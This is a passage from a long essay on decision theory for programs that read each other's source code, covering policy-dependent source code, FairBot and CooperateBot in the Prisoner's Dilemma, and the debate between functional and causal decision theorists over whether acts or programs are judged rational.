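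To predict the effects of changing its policy, the robot has to know what the new policy prescribes for the code it would then read. It can compare "take X whatever I read" with "take Y whatever I read", since each describes a consistent situation. But there is no consistent situation in which it correctly reads "A" and takes Y. A commenter noted that a robot with code B could read "A" if something had tampered with what it sees.

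For this reason Taylor thinks her proposal fits best with updateless decision theory, which compares policies. It fits less well with timeless decision theory, in which the agent takes its observations as given and compares the actions still open to it.

### What happens to spurious proofs

In the earlier choice between 1 dollar and 10 dollars, a spurious proof that taking 10 pays nothing could lead a program to take 1. Taylor says her proposal prevents this. The program proves that it takes 1 dollar by proving that code A does. But a program that accepts her view believes that if it took 10 dollars, its code would not be A. "Code A takes 1 dollar" and "I take 10 dollars" are then compatible, so the program can still work out what taking 10 dollars would pay. She concludes that it doesn't need the rule that it must take any action it proves it won't take.

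The program still needs a good conditional to replace the bad one that this removes. Taylor suggests that it could have a model of the world that predicts what it would observe under each policy. Theories such as physics would constrain the model without fully determining it. The model would contain the answers to "what if my policy were different?", so the program's choices would be only as good as those answers. Taylor says that every approach has to learn a good model somehow. That may be especially difficult here, because the program observes only the results of its actual policy.

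### No fact about what would have happened

Taylor calls her other alternative counterfactual nonrealism, a view she held until shortly before she wrote the essay. On this view, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. There are only the actions the robot takes and the observations it makes. Before the robot acts, it doesn't know what it will do, so several actions are possible from its perspective. It can use material conditionals such as "if I take X, I get at least 3" and choose the action with the best guaranteed result.

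Taylor builds a theory of this kind in *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*. In this theory, an agent considers what its decision logically implies according to its own beliefs. The proof-searching versions of updateless decision theory work in nearly the same way.

These conditionals are useful only while the agent is uncertain. Once someone knows that the robot takes X, "if it takes Y, it gets 0" and "if it takes Y, it gets 100" are both true, and neither helps them judge whether X was a good choice. Taylor gives this as her main reason for abandoning the view. An action can be undetermined for one agent and determined for another, which makes it hard for one agent to evaluate another's choice.

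A commenter replied that this relativism isn't a serious problem, because whichever agent knows more is more right. That would help if the agents disagreed about an ordinary fact, but here the agent that knows more is the one whose conditionals have become useless.

Taylor's other reason involves the counterfactual mugging problem. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the agent wants a policy of paying, because that policy earns $4,950 on average. After seeing tails, an agent that compares only its remaining actions refuses, because paying would lose $100 and gain nothing. Taylor says that nonrealism leads most naturally to timeless decision theory, which has this inconsistency. An agent that chooses a whole policy avoids it.

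Abram Demski, who objects to Taylor's preferred view, had also moved somewhat away from nonrealism. But he thinks that material conditionals express nonrealism poorly and that conditional probabilities would be more faithful to it. Demski would treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division, which avoids dividing by zero when the agent is certain that it won't take an action. He claims that an agent could then avoid the trap with 1 and 10 dollars.

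*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* takes a related approach. It requires that an agent be able to represent every proposition she can entertain, including ones about herself, and that she not have to consider events she thinks impossible. It recommends the Jeffrey-Bolker framework because it comes closer to meeting both requirements. This suits an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do, but a program that has already derived its own output would have no other output to compare it with.

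### Does the contradiction only move?

Demski doubts that policy-dependent source code solves much. He accepts that if the agent had acted differently, it might have had different code, but he asks why assuming this is better than keeping the code fixed and imagining that it ran differently. The new code could still contradict the process by which the programmers wrote it, in which case Taylor would only have moved the problem to an earlier step.

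Taylor replies that a world with different code can be consistent if its past is different too. So, unlike reasoning about "A returns Y", reasoning about different code doesn't have to stop before it reaches a contradiction. She admits that the theory isn't worked out, but claims that logical counterfactuals face a strong theoretical obstacle and that her proposal has no known obstacle of that kind.

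This seems a good answer to the objection that the view only moves the contradiction elsewhere. The programmers could have written B if history had been different, so supposing that they did involves no contradiction. But a consistent supposition can still be a poor guide to action, which is the subject of Demski's other objection.

He also asks how much the agent may use the results of its own calculations. An updateless agent judges policies as if it hadn't yet made its observations. If it also ignores what it has calculated, it has no good reason to trust its beliefs about which code produces which behaviour. Taylor says she wants an agent that ignores its observations in this way but keeps using the logical facts it derives. Demski thinks this may be the most reasonable version, though he expects it to bring back the familiar questions about spurious proofs and occasional random actions.

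### The luckier agent who goes right

Demski's main objection concerns an agent that repeatedly chooses between a left and a right path. Going left has always yielded 10, going right yields 5, and the agent has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite everything it has learned.

The most plausible world in which the agent has such code might be very different from the real one. Perhaps in that world this kind of repeated choice is rare, and going right would probably pay 100. The agent would then go right because of a payoff that the real world doesn't offer. Even a small chance of that payoff would be enough. If a tenth of the imagined worlds pay 100 for going right and the rest pay 5, going right pays 14.5 on average.

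Taylor answered that logical counterfactuals have the same problem, because it is also strange to suppose that a program known to maximise its payoff goes right when left is obviously better. If an agent does go right, she argued, it is more reasonable to conclude that it isn't a pure maximiser. An agent that intends to go right on the hundredth turn should expect to find an exception in its code.

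Demski then built his example out of such exceptions. He imagined one possible program for each number N. Program N normally goes left, but it goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on at most 1/N of them. He assumed that these programs run in a wide variety of worlds, about 10% of which are far better than the real one. One of the first ten or so programs therefore probably runs in a very good world.

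The real agent can't tell at first that it isn't this lucky program. The lucky program would go right whenever its share of right turns fell to one in ten, so going left at that point would prove that the agent is not the lucky program. The agent goes right each time to avoid this bad news. With payoffs of 10 for left and 5 for right, it averages 9.5 per turn instead of the 10 it would get by always going left. Demski warns that he is guessing at how such an agent would reason, since Taylor hasn't specified a decision procedure.

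Taylor's longer reply distinguishes what an agent thinks it wants from what its behaviour maximises. Suppose it thinks it wants to go left as often as possible, and it considers a policy of going right on the tenth turn. There are three ways to explain such a policy:

- going right on that turn really does maximise left turns,
- the agent is maximising something else, or
- the agent isn't a maximiser at all.

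A logical counterfactual keeps the maximising code fixed, so the explanation for going right has to be that it maximises left turns. Taylor considers this the strangest of the three explanations. She grants that the other two may also be problematically strange, because each odd decision is further evidence that an unusual process produced the agent.

Taylor compares this to the smoking lesion problem described earlier. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about its situation, so it may refuse to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. She expects her proposal to have much in common with this theory, because both treat the kind of agent you are as a consequence of your policy. She thinks the lesion problem should be re-examined before anyone draws firm conclusions from the comparison.

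Taylor's reply makes the imagined worlds more believable, and Demski found the approach more plausible after hearing it. But her reply doesn't answer his earlier complaint that the payoffs in those worlds have little to do with the choice at hand. A designer who had to choose between the two programs would want the one that always goes left. Demski still expected the proposal to fail on this problem. In a later list of her posts, Taylor noted that policy-dependent source code works less well than she had thought when she wrote the essay.

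### Which code to imagine

Another commenter pointed out that "if I had taken Y, my code would have been different" doesn't specify which code the agent would have had. Taylor agreed, but said that in most decision problems it makes no difference which replacement the agent imagines, and that the agent can sometimes assume a whole family of programs. She accepted that this still leaves theoretical problems.

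One commenter proposed the smallest edit, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl's treatment of counterfactuals: replace A with a program exactly like it except that it returns Y in this situation. Taylor accepts this as one version of her proposal. The imagined agent would then have learned everything the real one has, which might remove some of the temptation in Demski's example.

But inserting a special case has its own risks. Taylor mentions Troll Bridge, a problem in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason. A program that crosses only because someone inserted the line "cross this bridge" might count as crossing for a bad reason. The agent would then conclude that crossing is dangerous, even though a program with a good reason could cross safely.

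Someone else in the discussion thinks such choices are unavoidable. To reason about what would have happened if a vase had not broken, we first have to delete "the vase is broken" from what we know, along with anything that implies it. There are often several ways to do this, and they can lead to different conclusions. This commenter is content to let an engineer choose among them. An engineer who builds a program for an open-source game can also make that choice, but the program then acts on it, and it can determine which move looks better.

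### Two FairBots and two CooperateBots

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, we can test the proposal by asking what a cooperating program would have earned if it had defected. We use FairBot and CooperateBot, neither of which computes this counterfactual itself. In the starting case, each plays against an identical copy and earns 3.

Two replacements are enough to show the possibilities. One is DefectBot, and the other is the smallest edit to the original program, which defects if it reads the original's text and otherwise behaves like the original. The table gives the payoff to the program that we suppose defects.

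| Original pair | Replacement | Only this program's code changes | The copy's code changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two FairBots | DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| Two FairBots | Smallest edit | 1 | 3 |
| Two CooperateBots | DefectBot | 5 | 1 |
| Two CooperateBots | Smallest edit | 5 | 3 |

For FairBot, no entry is above 3. If only one program changes, the remaining FairBot defects against the replacement. This is also true when the two FairBots are written differently, a case where the output question left open whether the proof of cooperation would still exist. Here the second FairBot searches for a proof about the replacement's code and finds none. Cooperation is therefore the better choice, and showing this requires no impossible supposition.

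The two entries of 3 for the smallest edit come from the same effect that sent the robot back to X. If both programs change, neither reads the original text, so the exception never applies and both cooperate. If we also require the program to defect in the imagined game, that rules out this edit, and every remaining replacement defects against its own copy and earns 1.

With that requirement, the choice of replacement makes no difference in these two examples. It can still matter against opponents that react to the text, such as the program that checks whether the fifth character is an "a".

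For two CooperateBots, everything depends on whether the copy changes too. Taylor's description of the robot doesn't settle this, because the robot is alone.

Her idea that the supposition reaches back to the programmers does suggest an answer. If one programmer wrote CooperateBot and gave the same file to both players, the simplest history in which one player has different code is probably one where the programmer wrote a different file, so both copies change. If two programmers independently wrote the same text, changing one program gives no obvious reason to change the other. The payoff for defecting would then depend on how the programs came to be identical, even though their code and the rules of the game are the same in both cases.

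A shared origin is also harder to apply when the programs only resemble each other. We might try to change the original program wherever it occurs inside the opponent, even in disguised form. In a separate discussion of replacing parts of programs, a commenter showed that this rule is too permissive. Write 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, and suppose that program p returns 1. Let r be what the opponent returns when computed without any reference to p. We can rewrite the opponent as

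r + x(p − 1)

for any number x. Since p is 1, the extra term is 0 and the opponent returns the same thing as before. But if we now replace p with 0, the result is r − x, which can be any number we like. To avoid this, we have to say which occurrences of p are really part of the opponent and which ones we added by rewriting it. The commenter proposed allowing only changes to parts already present in the opponent's own code, but didn't claim to have a general way of recognising when such a part computes the same thing as p.

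## Whether decision theory judges acts or programs

A designer can rank programs by what they earn without supposing anything impossible. People disagree about whether that ranking also determines what it is rational for a running program to do. Some think it does, and that there is no further question for decision theory. Others think decision theory is about acts, and that the best program to submit may be one that acts irrationally.

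Suppose a designer knows that her opponent is FairBot. Any program that defects against FairBot earns her 1, and one that provably cooperates earns her 3, so she submits a program that cooperates. Her program considers both moves and returns the one it rates higher. FairBot proves that this will be C and returns C, and the computer permanently records FairBot's move before her program runs. Against a recorded C, the payoff table gives her 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting.

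Both sides can agree that she submitted the right program. They disagree about whether her program acts rationally when it now returns C.

### Choosing source code

Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, holds that decision theory asks what source code an agent should be running, not what it should choose with some unpredictable free will. He describes functional decision theory as the result of using causal decision theory to select the code an agent takes into a problem like Newcomb's. On this account, the causal decision theorist's mistake is being a causal decision theorist, rather than taking both boxes. By the time she chooses, a reliable predictor has already left out the million, so she can do no better than take both.

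Casper also uses the choice of code to define the kind of dependence that functional decision theory needs. A prediction depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that choosing the agent's source code can't remove. Suppose an engineer writes the code of an agent who may have the lesion from the smoking example. Whether the agent smokes now follows from the engineer's code, so smoking is no longer a sign of the lesion, and the lesion doesn't depend on the agent. If the engineer instead writes code for an agent in Newcomb's problem, the predictor studies that code and still predicts correctly, so the correlation between the prediction and the agent's choice remains.

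By this test, FairBot's and CliqueBot's moves both depend on the program each one reads. Casper's question therefore differs from Yudkowsky and Soares's rule, under which an agent asks which output of its own function would be best. The best code to run against CliqueBot is CliqueBot's own, which earns 3. A program with any other text earns at most 1, whatever it outputs.

Beren Millidge gave a more explicit account in June 2026. He treats the agent's policy as a program and the environment as another program, which takes the policy as input and returns a payoff. Functional decision theory then becomes a search over all policy programs:

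Policy* = argmax over Policy of Env(Policy)

In a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, the environment runs the policy once for each player and looks up the payoff. With the payoffs used here, a policy that cooperates earns 3 and a policy that defects earns 1. The environment runs each candidate policy as written, so the search doesn't require supposing that a program returns something other than its actual output.

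Millidge thinks causal decision theorists have a different environment in mind. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the policy and fills the boxes, and then something overrides the policy's output. He compares this to a cosmic ray that flips a bit at the moment of decision. If an agent could override its policy in a way the predictor couldn't foresee, taking both boxes would be correct. In the FairBot case, the designer would get 5 if her machine misfired and printed D after FairBot had moved.

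If the environment can read the policy's text as well as run it, Millidge's search evaluates changes to the program. This counterfactual is clear, but whoever writes the environment must decide where it calls the policy and where it contains fixed code. With two CooperateBots, if both moves are calls to the policy, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. If the twin is a separate file with the same text, the search changes only one player, so defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. The formula gives the right answer for each environment, but we can't use it to work out which one we are in.

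It also describes a search by someone who doesn't yet have a program, whereas an agent that runs the search during a game already has one. As with SwapBot, the program that the search selects may win only because of its text, which differs from the searching agent's.

### Settling what the code does

If an agent chooses its source code, some earlier code must have made that choice, and still earlier code must have chosen that code. A commenter on Casper's post raised this regress and added that if agents could choose their code, causal decision theorists would choose the same code as functional decision theorists.

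Vladimir Nesov replied that an agent settles how its source code behaves and what others can predict about it, but doesn't choose the code itself. He borrows a picture from the theory of programming languages, in which we start with no information about a program's behaviour and the code adds details until no more follow. The possible partial descriptions form a space called a domain, and the program's actual behaviour is one point in it. On Nesov's account, the agent decides only which point its code determines, and everything else, including what predictors conclude, follows from that.

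A program that returns C to FairBot and one that returns D are different programs. The designer's program already has fixed code, and it determines which move it returns by evaluating both. FairBot's proof was about that same move. There is no regress, because nothing in this process chooses the code.

This seems a better account than Casper's of what a running program can control, but it doesn't make the output question easier. The program's code determines only one of the two points, so to compare them we still have to work out what would follow if it determined the other. Another commenter said that if you pick A, your source code will have been such that you picked A, which is close to Taylor's proposal.

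Another commenter, who defends the family of theories that includes functional decision theory, objects to the idea of choosing source code for a different reason. In the commenter's example, a being called Alpha rewards only agents whose code picks the first option in alphabetical order, and punishes agents that reach the same choice in any other way. The alphabetical code is then the most useful code to have, but the commenter still calls it irrational.

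We can build a similar opponent for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates only with programs that choose between "cooperate" and "defect" by alphabetical order. A designer who submits such a program earns 3, and any other program earns at most 1. She should submit it, but that doesn't make alphabetical order a good way to reason.

So even some defenders of functional decision theory distinguish the most useful program from the most rational one. The commenter claims that the two are the same only when an agent's payoff depends on which choices it is disposed to make, not on the exact algorithm that makes them. A game against FairBot nearly meets this condition, since FairBot responds only to its opponent's move, though it must also be able to prove what that move is.

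### Gauthier on dispositions

Philosophers were having a similar argument about people before these writers applied it to source code. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines David Gauthier's argument that it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards people who share it, because this gives you the best results you can achieve in dealing with them. Gauthier also argues that once you have the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

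Gauthier considers people who make agreements in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma. He assumes that they are "translucent", so that others can often tell what they intend. Others won't make agreements with anyone who plans to break them. People therefore benefit from being trustworthy, and Gauthier concludes that it is rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would benefit them more. Visible source code is an extreme form of translucency, and FairBot doesn't cooperate with programs that would defect against it.

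Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, gives the standard objection. He accepts that a disposition can be in your interests and rational to acquire, but denies that this makes it rational to act on. In his example, you and he are on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. You try to make him your slave by regularly threatening to explode a bomb, so he protects his freedom by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow you both up unless he gives you a coconut. The disposition was worth acquiring, but he will die if he acts on it now, and he could save himself by handing over the coconut.

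To handle this, Gauthier revised his view to require that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. Parfit replies that if the disposition had saved his life some time before, then on the revised view he should still refuse to hand over the coconut. He suggests that Gauthier could instead require that having the disposition benefits the agent at the time of acting. But trustworthiness helps people while they are negotiating an agreement, and it may no longer help once they have to keep it. The designer's program is in that position, because being a cooperator helped while FairBot was reading its code, and FairBot has now finished.

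Parfit also reports an objection by Shelly Kagan to the original form of Gauthier's argument. Gauthier started from the standard theory that an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent. He argued that, on this theory, it is rational to believe his own theory instead, and concluded that his theory is true. But if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, since they conflict, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs are rational according to it.

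Casper's argument has the same structure, because he uses causal decision theory to select functional decision theory. A commenter asked him why we should care what causal decision theory recommends if it recommends its own replacement. Casper answered that he doesn't especially care. The commenter suggested revising our views until they are consistent, which might lead from causal decision theory to functional decision theory, since only the latter recommends itself. Casper pointed out that no sensible theory always recommends itself, since any sensible theory would recommend switching to another if mind police punished everyone who used it.

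Parfit also considers a defence Gauthier might give, that a trustworthy person can't break her promise, so it can't be rational for her to do so. Parfit replies that someone could have acted otherwise, in the relevant sense, if nothing but her desires or dispositions stopped her. By that standard the designer's program could have defected, because only its code stopped it.

Another of Parfit's arguments doesn't transfer as well. Gauthier held that if a policy is rational, the actions it requires can't be irrational. Parfit answers that a good policy requires only the disposition, and that the acts that are bad for the agent are unwelcome side effects. He says that if the policy was good for the agent and its success did require the acts, they couldn't be bad for the agent.

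A person with a firm disposition to keep promises can still break one, but a deterministic program whose code returns C to FairBot can't return D. FairBot cooperates because of a proof that the program will return C, so the policy can't succeed unless the program makes that move. Gauthier's argument is therefore stronger for programs than for people. A causal decision theorist can still reply that the move is only logically necessary and doesn't cause FairBot's cooperation, which is already settled.

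### The case for judging acts

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his comments in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He explains that decision theorists commonly accept that it would sometimes be better to be irrational. He gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, in which two rational players defect but would do better if they were irrational and cooperated. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that cooperating is rational, while Schwarz concludes that irrational players can do better than rational ones.

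Schwarz also considers someone who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Functional decision theory implies that she shouldn't pay, because people who don't pay are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz answers that she is already being blackmailed, and that avoiding this isn't one of her options. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

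Schwarz accepts that agents who follow functional decision theory do better in one sense, the one that matters to an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. But he prefers to test a theory by how well its followers do in each decision problem, however the problem came about. A commenter objected that if predictors are perfect, the situations where causal decision theorists do better never arise. Schwarz replied that the predictors in his examples are fallible.

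FairBot isn't fallible if its formal system is sound, because it then never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The commenter's objection therefore applies fully to the designer's program. Schwarz's test would compare the 3 that the program earns with a 5 that no program can earn by running as written.

Even an engineer wouldn't always choose functional decision theory. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a problem called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts a million dollars in an opaque box only if she has worked out that you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. A second box contains $1,000, and everyone sensible takes both. People who would take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and those who would take both leave with $1,001,000. A commenter replied that others often reward us for being trustworthy,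 while vengeful demons are rare. That seems true, but it implies that the best disposition depends on which problems the agent is likely to face.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear what they are judging. A theory can judge acts, characters, decision procedures or many other things. It can also give a standard of success without giving a good method for meeting it. In chess, for example, the standard is checkmate, but you play better if you follow rules of thumb such as not bringing your queen out too early. MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which decision procedure is best to run, while causal and evidential decision theory judge acts directly, in which case the theories aren't rivals.

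MacAskill proposes using causal decision theory to judge everything separately, including acts and the sort of person to be. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can then be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for instance because others may be able to tell what sort of person you are and treat you accordingly.

His main objection to functional decision theory is that it violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that you should take the best option when you are certain what each one will give you. In his example, you must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box, and she errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory implies that you should take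 the left box.

Judged before the prediction, a policy of taking the left box risks death once in a trillion trillion cases and otherwise saves $100, so it is the better policy unless you would pay more than 10²⁶ dollars to avoid dying. Demski replied to MacAskill that the choice should be judged this way. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should also have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, and should judge agents by how they do in the whole setup. The FairBot case comes with such a setup, in which programs that provably cooperate get 3 and programs that defect get 1.

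The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog sides with MacAskill in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). He finds it interesting to ask how to program an AI and which dispositions to have, but he holds that decision theory is about which decisions are rational. He also rejects the argument that functional decision theory gets its followers the most utility. He says each theory does best by its own measure, so the argument begs the question.

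One commenter replied that he was free to win the argument by definition, but then didn't need to write the rest of the essay. Another said that he assumes causal decision theory when he asks what an act achieves "at this point", and that the same reasoning would favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Both replies have some force, but they also apply to the opposing view. Anyone who defines decision theory as the study of what code to run also wins by definition. A third commenter, who prefers evidential decision theory, thinks it is wishful to expect that a choice that was rational to plan will still be rational when the time comes.

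Another reply is that an agent can't tell whether it is the real agent or the predictor's simulation. Bentham's Bulldog answers that he is conscious, and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. A critic pointed out that if this difference could affect his decision, the simulation wouldn't predict it well.

For programs, we can calculate how much this reply establishes. Suppose the opponent runs the designer's program once and copies its move. The program can't distinguish that run from the real one and assigns each a probability of one half. Let r be the probability that the other run cooperates.

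- In the copied run, returning C instead of D makes the opponent cooperate. This gains 3 if the real run cooperates and 4 if it defects.
- In the real run, returning C instead of D loses 2 if the opponent cooperates and 1 if it defects.

The average gain from cooperating is

½[3r + 4(1 − r)] − ½[2r + (1 − r)] = (3 − 2r)/2

which is at least one half. Even a program that follows causal decision theory therefore cooperates, provided that it cares about its designer's payoff in both runs. But FairBot proves things about its opponent without running it. Its opponent knows that it is in the real run, so this argument gives it no reason to cooperate.

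### After FairBot has moved

For Casper and Millidge, the designer's answer leaves the program nothing more to decide, because the best code to run against FairBot returns C and the program is already running it. On Nesov's account, the program still has a decision to make, but its deliberation determines both its own move and the fact FairBot proved. If we judge that fact by its consequences, as functional decision theory does, C is the rational move.

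MacAskill's principle leads to the opposite conclusion about the program. The recorded move is C, so defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3, which makes defecting the rational act. He can still say that the designer was right to submit a program that cooperates. The distinction in the 2026 essay leads to the same two conclusions.

Schwarz argues that if you could bind yourself in advance to taking one box, you should, but that you would later only be carrying out the plan, not deciding to take one box. By the same reasoning, we could say that the designer makes a rational decision and her program makes none. This description fits FairBot, which follows a simple rule, better than it fits a program that compares its moves before returning one. If this comparison doesn't count as deciding because the code fixes the result, it is hard to see how any deterministic agent could decide anything.

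These views can all use the same payoff table. They agree that a cooperator gets 3 against FairBot, that a defector gets 1, and that a machine that misfired after FairBot moved would earn its designer 5. They disagree about how to complete the sentence "if the program returned D, its designer would get ...". One side says 1 and the other says 5.

Schwarz thinks ordinary English supports the causal answer, because FairBot's move is already on record. He advises Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently. They could say instead that we should judge an act by supposing that functional decision theory recommends it. Both sides could then accept 5 for the act and 1 for the policy, and they would disagree only about which number determines whether an act is rational.

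*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, an essay from July 2026, takes this approach. It proposes keeping the recommendations of functional decision theory but no longer calling the acts rational. On this view, agents should commit now to whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier, even though keeping the commitment may later be irrational. The writer doesn't prefer this framing, but thinks it makes the recommendations easier to accept. The framing is almost literally true of programs, since submitting code is a commitment.

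Still, the dispute does not seem to be entirely verbal. Gauthier defended his view by saying that "rationality" was a technical term. Parfit replied that he was asking what it is rational to do in the ordinary sense, and that Gauthier's view would be trivial if it only stipulated a new sense. A person who was rescued in return for a promise, and who could now safely break it, wants to know what to do. The two sides give her different advice, and she can follow either.

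The designer's program can't use such advice, because its code already determines what it will do. The designer can use it, but both sides give her the same advice about what her program should return. If she wrote a program that held FairBot's move fixed and compared the payoffs 5 and 3, FairBot would find no proof that it cooperates, and she would get 1.

The two sides may still recommend different ways of building a cooperator. Schwarz would keep causal decision theory and change what the agent cares about. If the program adds w times the opponent's payoff to its own, it prefers to cooperate with a cooperator when 3 + 3w > 5, which means w > 2/3. But at that level it also prefers to cooperate with DefectBot, because 5w > 1 + w, so its designer gets 0 in that game.

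A more selective motive works better. Suppose the program searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and its utility falls by more than 2 if it defects after finding one. If it finds a proof, defecting is worth less than the 3 it gets from cooperating, so it cooperates. Otherwise it defects, because defecting is better against either move. This program follows causal decision theory with unusual preferences, and it returns the same moves as FairBot.

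## When the designers themselves are predictable or alike

A designer can compare programs without supposing anything impossible, because she could have submitted any of them. But a designer can also be a predictable system, such as a company that follows written rules or a program that writes other programs. If a known procedure picks the designer's program, that choice is as fixed as CooperateBot's move. Asking what the designer would have earned with a different program then seems to raise the same problem as asking what CooperateBot would have earned by defecting.

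### The designer as a procedure

Suppose the designer follows a deterministic procedure M, which reads the rules of the game and returns the text of a program, p. "What if she had submitted p'?" then means "What if M had returned p'?", but M always returns p for these rules. Demski raised a similar worry about the programmers of Taylor's robot. We could ask instead about whoever chose M, but that person may follow a procedure too, and so on.

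The regress stops at any level where the rest of the game depends on the procedure only through what it returns. Write W(s, M) for the designer's payoff when the submitted text is s and her procedure is M. The condition is that, for every text s and every other procedure N,

W(s, M) = W(s, N).

If this condition holds, we can answer the question about M by replacing M with a procedure that only prints p'. That procedure does return p', so we suppose nothing impossible, and the condition guarantees that the payoff is the same. The condition holds, for example, if the other designer knows nothing about M, chooses her program independently of M, and submits a program that reads only the submitted text.

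The same replacement doesn't work for programs. If we replace CliqueBot with a program that always returns D, the opponent reads different source code and may change its move for that reason alone. The condition therefore fails for programs whose source code is visible, but it can still hold for designers, because nobody reads their own procedures.

In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a 2009 talk about choice in a deterministic world, Gary Drescher gives an example that meets the condition. An agent in a computer simulation stands between some fruit and a cliff. It works out that moving right would get it the fruit and moving left would take it over the edge, so it moves right. The program determined this move from the start, but the agent still had to work out where moving left would lead, and it doesn't move left because of what it worked out. Drescher says that denying that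 the agent chooses because the outcome was already determined is like denying that a computer adds up a list of numbers because the total was already determined.

The cliff's effect depends only on where the agent goes. The condition fails when something else in the game depends on the designer's procedure in another way, for instance because the other designer runs the same procedure, the opponent has predicted its output, or someone copied the procedure before it changed.

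### Two designers who choose alike

Suppose each designer may submit only CooperateBot or DefectBot. Both programs ignore what they read, so the designers are in effect playing the base game themselves. Suppose also that whichever program a designer picks, the other designer picks the same one with probability r. If she counts this correlation, her average payoffs are:

- CooperateBot: 3r
- DefectBot: r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r

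CooperateBot earns more when r is greater than 5/7 (about 71%), the same threshold as for the opponent who usually made the same move as the program. If she instead holds the other designer's program fixed, r doesn't matter and DefectBot is always better, just as defecting is in the base game.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the twin dilemma from *Functional Decision Theory*, defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does, while the twin's cooperation is worth $1 million, so the threshold for r is only 50.05%.

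Counting how often designers match can lead us to overestimate r. Suppose 90% of designers submit DefectBot and all choose independently. Any two of them match 82% of the time, which is above 5/7. But a designer who submits CooperateBot meets another CooperateBot only 10% of the time, so she averages 0.3, while a designer who submits DefectBot averages 1.4. Designers match often because DefectBot is popular, and choosing CooperateBot gives her no reason to think the other designer is more likely to have chosen it too.

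We can separate the two sources of matching. Say that the other designer runs the same procedure with probability s. Otherwise she chooses in some unrelated way and submits CooperateBot with probability x. If the procedure is shared, submitting CooperateBot instead of DefectBot means getting 3 instead of 1, a gain of 2. If it isn't shared, she loses 1 + x on average. CooperateBot is therefore better when

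2s > (1 − s)(1 + x).

If unrelated designers always defect, s has to be above 1/3; if they always cooperate, above 1/2; and if they are equally likely to do either, above 3/7. At s = 3/7, the total probability of a match is 3/7 + ½ × 4/7 = 5/7, which agrees with the first calculation.

The main practical difficulty is deciding what counts as the same procedure. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* represents the decision-maker as one of several correlated computations, which leads to mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but someone still has to specify which computations are correlated. Even with that settled, a causal decision theorist can be certain that the other designer runs the same procedure and still submit DefectBot.

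### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Sanity and Survival*, reports running almost exactly this game with twenty friends, using the same payoffs in dollars. Each friend sent him one move, C or D, to be played against all nineteen others, much as if they had submitted CooperateBot or DefectBot. Everyone would have received $57 if they had all cooperated and $19 if they had all defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, and six cooperated and got $15 each.

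Hofstadter had hoped that most would cooperate. His argument runs as follows:

1. If reasoning alone settles the answer, all rational players reach the same answer, just as everyone who divides 507 by 13 correctly gets 39.
2. So either they all choose C or they all choose D.
3. Each player gets $57 in the first case and $19 in the second.
4. A rational player therefore chooses C.

He calls players superrational if they reason like this and rely on each other to do so. He thinks you should cooperate even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes. If you notice a mistake in your division and correct your answer from 49 to 39, the numbers in the other envelopes don't change, but you now expect them to be 39.

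His friend Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it. Nothing he did would affect the others, so he treated their answers as fixed and defected. Scott Buresh assumed that everyone thought as he did. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he expected about a third of the others to cooperate, and he calculated that he would earn more by defecting. Buresh used the similarity to predict what the others would do, which causal decision theory also permits, but not to work out what would follow from his own choice.

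The dispute is therefore about step 4. A causal decision theorist can accept the first three steps and conclude that rational players all choose D and get $19. The comparison with division doesn't help Hofstadter defend that step, because a pupil doesn't write 39 on the grounds that the class would be better off if everyone wrote 39.

Drescher gives a reason why payoffs might settle the answer in one case and not in the other. He thinks a choice is a computation that selects an action by how desirable things would be if the agent took it, so payoffs belong in the computation. He also argues that what would be true if the agent acted need not be caused by the action. In a deterministic universe, he might want the state of the universe a billion years ago to have been one that leads, by the laws of physics, to his right hand being raised now. If so, he need only raise his hand. This doesn't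 cause or change anything in the past, but he can still act for the sake of it. Similarly, if he and his opponent both solve the Prisoner's Dilemma correctly, and he finds that cooperating is the solution, then his opponent finds the same.

In *Wanted*, the psychologist Joachim Krueger (2003) also links the dispute to determinism. He argues that we can regard defecting as a free and rational choice, but that this view conflicts with a behavioural science that claims to be deterministic.

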